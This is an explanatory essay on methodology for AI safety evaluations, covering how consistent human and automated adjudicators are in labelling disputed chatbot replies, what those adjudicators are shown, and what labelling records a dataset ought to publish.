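A team that relies on a single senior reviewer should find out how much its labels depend on that person. The most direct check is to have a second senior reviewer judge a random sample of the contested conversations without seeing the first reviewer's rulings. If the two differ on 22 of 100 conversations and each is stricter in 11, replacing the first reviewer with the second would barely change the failure rate. If the first is stricter in 19 and the second in 3, they have different standards, because chance would produce so uneven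 a split less than once in a thousand samples. The first reviewer then labels 16 more of the 100 conversations unsafe than the second does. In a test where 4 percent of conversations are contested, using the first reviewer instead of the second would raise the published failure rate by 0.64 percentage points.

The earlier check for slips, in which a reviewer labels old cases again, also shows how consistent the reviewer is. Two reviewers who apply the same standard and are equally inconsistent would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier rulings. If the reviewers in the example reverse themselves on 6 cases in 100, inconsistency explains only about 6 of their 22 disagreements, but if they reverse themselves on 20, it explains nearly all of them. Mixing the returned cases with new ones makes them harder to recognise. Farrant and colleagues list as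 a limitation of the POINT stroke trial that nobody resubmitted cases to see whether adjudicators had changed over time.

The easiest way to check whether reviewers are consistent is to compare the share of conversations each one calls unsafe, which doesn't require anyone to review a conversation twice. If the team assigns contested conversations at random, each reviewer should get a similar mix and call a similar share unsafe. With 200 conversations each, chance accounts for gaps of up to about 10 percentage points, so the gap between rates of 62 and 45 percent would be too large to attribute to chance. The comparison doesn't work if the suicide specialist gets all the crisis conversations. It also misses disagreement between reviewers who call the same share unsafe but pick different conversations, so it works best when a second reviewer also rules on some of them.

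The protocol by Cook and colleagues makes such checks easy. One adjudicator reads every case, so the team can compare all the others with that person. But that adjudicator's habits can also affect every label, and agreement with the adjudicator would not show that anyone is right.

How closely people agree with a senior reviewer can depend heavily on their training. In *STARD 2015 was reproducible in a large set of studies on glaucoma*, three people rated published studies against a checklist. Their agreement with a senior rater (kappa) was 0.93 for a junior eye doctor with introductory training in that kind of research, 0.70 for an ophthalmologist and 0.55 for a pharmacology researcher. There was only one rater from each background, so we can't tell which background makes a good rater. The junior doctor may have rated the studies most accurately, or may have learned the senior's habits along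 with the method.

### Automated judges that can't agree

Language models can settle far more disputes than any human panel could, but combining several of them doesn't guarantee a stable result. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch, a small change to a model's weights meant to restore the safety it loses during further training for a new task. Three language models judged the replies, and the majority verdict became the label.

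The three judges were unanimous on 22.4 percent of 275,966 replies. Most labels were a choice between two options, such as "refused" and "complied", and three coin tosses would all match 25 percent of the time. The choice of judge also affected whether the patch seemed to work. The table shows the average change in safety score, in percentage points, for four groups of patched models.

| Patched models | Majority | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
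|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

For the Qwen3 models, the patch improved safety according to the majority label and the Llama judge, but harmed it according to the other two judges. The majority score can rise while most judges' scores fall because it counts a reply as safe whenever at least two of the three judges do. If the Gemma judge stops calling a reply safe but the other two still do, Gemma's score drops and the majority label stays the same. Part of the gap may also arise because the single-judge figures leave out three of the twelve models in the first two groups.

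Han and Takahashi prefer the majority because it prevents one unusual judge from deciding the result. That is a fair reason to avoid a single judge, but it doesn't make this majority reliable. When they had another AI model check a sample, it agreed with the majority on 95 percent of multiple-choice knowledge questions, 79 percent of replies to harmful requests and only 52.5 percent of replies to requests for help with cyberattacks. They call the sizes of their effects "directional", but with judges this inconsistent, even the direction is uncertain for some models.

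The team also compared five ways of combining the votes. Counting a reply as safe if any one judge said so would have raised the gain for the smallest Llama models from 8.5 to 26.6 points. The team chose the majority rule, which gave much smaller gains, so it doesn't seem to have picked the rule that made its patch look best. But it chose after seeing how each rule affected the result, and fixing the rule beforehand avoids any question of whether the result influenced the choice.

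High agreement between automated judges can be just as misleading. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, had one small Llama model judge each reply three times with differently worded instructions. It gave the same label all three times for 75.1 percent of about 2.5 million replies, but three versions of one model will share that model's errors. The tasks differ, so the two unanimity rates aren't strictly comparable.

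An automated adjudicator may also fail to follow the rubric. Reynolds cites an experiment in which judges were given modified safety definitions. They changed 5 percent of their verdicts on average, but applying the definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15 percent. Reynolds also ran a small test of three judge models, giving each two different amounts of information. With either amount, no model found more than 2 of the 11 replies that Reynolds had labelled partial successes. A team can check its own adjudicator by changing one rule in the rubric and counting how many of the affected rulings change.

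### What the adjudicator is allowed to see

Two recent protocols limit the information an automated adjudicator gets. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, studied whether models that understand a harmful request are more willing to help when it includes concrete detail. Three language models labelled 32,000 outputs, and an automated adjudicator ruled on the 6,438 (20.1 percent) with the most important disagreements. It received one item at a time, with the prompt, the output, a description of the intended request, the rubric and the three earlier labels. Its instructions were to ignore which model wrote the output, the overall results and the expected direction of the findings. It had to give a one-sentence reason for each ruling and quote the deciding phrase.

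The protocol still shows the adjudicator more than necessary. The adjudicator sees the three earlier labels, which may sway it. It also sees a code marking the prompt as the vague or the detailed version, which is the comparison the study makes. An endpoint committee that knew each patient's drug would be in a similar position. The adjudicator could often work out the version from the prompt itself, but the study would lose nothing by deleting the code.

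The rulings made a moderate difference in this study. Concrete detail lowered the average safety score by 0.44 points on a 0-to-4 scale with the final labels, and by 0.50 with labels that combined the three models' votes and scores. To check the final labels, two people labelled 400 records without knowing the automated labels, and a third settled their disagreements. The final labels matched the human labels in 76.5 percent of cases on whether a reply gave unsafe help, and in 40.4 percent on the exact safety score. The sample contained extra borderline cases, so agreement on the whole dataset should be higher.

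Gupta and Tanwisuth let their adjudicators see much less. They studied how a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, changes the model's replies. Their judges saw only the reply and sorted it into one of six types, such as refusing, asking for clarification or giving safe help. A panel of automated judges then ruled on about 612,000 disputed replies. The panel saw the reply and the earlier labels, but not the user's request or the system prompt. This kept the labels from reflecting the operator's instructions.

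It also removed information needed for labelling. One person, who likewise saw only the replies, matched the final label on 72 of 105 replies. But the automated labels agreed on only 5 of the 27 replies that this rater called safe help. Safe help means offering a harmless alternative to a dangerous request, and it can look the same as an ordinary answer when the request isn't shown. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that both the rater and the judges had also misapplied the rubric in places, so the missing request explains only part of the disagreement.

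A team should therefore hide from adjudicators whatever reveals the result it hopes for, and show them everything the rule depends on. An adjudicator who saw only the chatbot's kind reply to the man whose girlfriend had moved out would have no reason to look for a crisis number, because the words that might call for one are in the man's message.

### What a dataset should publish

Readers can check a ruling only if the dataset keeps what came before it. A record for that conversation might look like this:

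| What to publish | Example | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Labeller 4: safe. Labeller 9: unsafe | Recalculate the result without the ruling |
| Original reasons | 4: he means the breakup. 9: he may mean his life | See what the dispute was about |
| Ruling and its reason | Unsafe, because the rule covers possible suicidal thoughts | Tell a correction from a policy choice |
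| Reviewer identifier | Reviewer 2 | Compare reviewers' habits |
| Procedure | Ruled alone, saw the whole conversation and both labels | Judge how independent the ruling was |
| Rubric version and reason for review | Version 3, labellers disagreed | Weight the case correctly and spot rule changes |

The reviewers' identifiers can be code numbers, with a note of each person's training. Without identifiers, nobody outside the team can tell whether one reviewer made most of the "unsafe" rulings.

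Publishing the reasons for experts' disagreements can show how much the disputes mattered. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* tested AI on the medical records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 reference answers (65 percent). Adjudication settled another 143, and the researchers published the reason for each type of disagreement. In 39 percent of the settled cases the two answers were interchangeable, and in another 36 percent the difference had no clinical importance. Only about 12 of the 143 disputes were clinically significant. The researchers also reported leaving the other 31 answers out of the analysis, on which both experts or the adjudicator had abstained.

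An evaluation should report its result under each set of labels. In the earlier test of 200 conversations, with 10 agreed failures and 8 contested replies, a team might report a failure rate of 7.5 percent after adjudication, 6.0 percent with the first labeller's labels and 8.0 percent with the second's. It might add that, depending on the rulings, the rate could have been anywhere from 5 to 9 percent. Wang and colleagues report their main effect with and without the adjudicated labels, and Cook and colleagues plan to publish their trial's result with the hospitals' own labels as well. Doshi could question the rulings in PLATO only because the FDA's records still had the site doctors' counts.

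Cook and colleagues don't plan to test whether the two results differ statistically, because both come from the same patients. An AI team can handle that overlap by randomly drawing a new set of conversations from its test, the same size as the original and with repeats allowed. It then calculates the failure rate under both sets of labels, records the difference, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The spread of those differences shows how precisely the test has measured the effect of the rulings.
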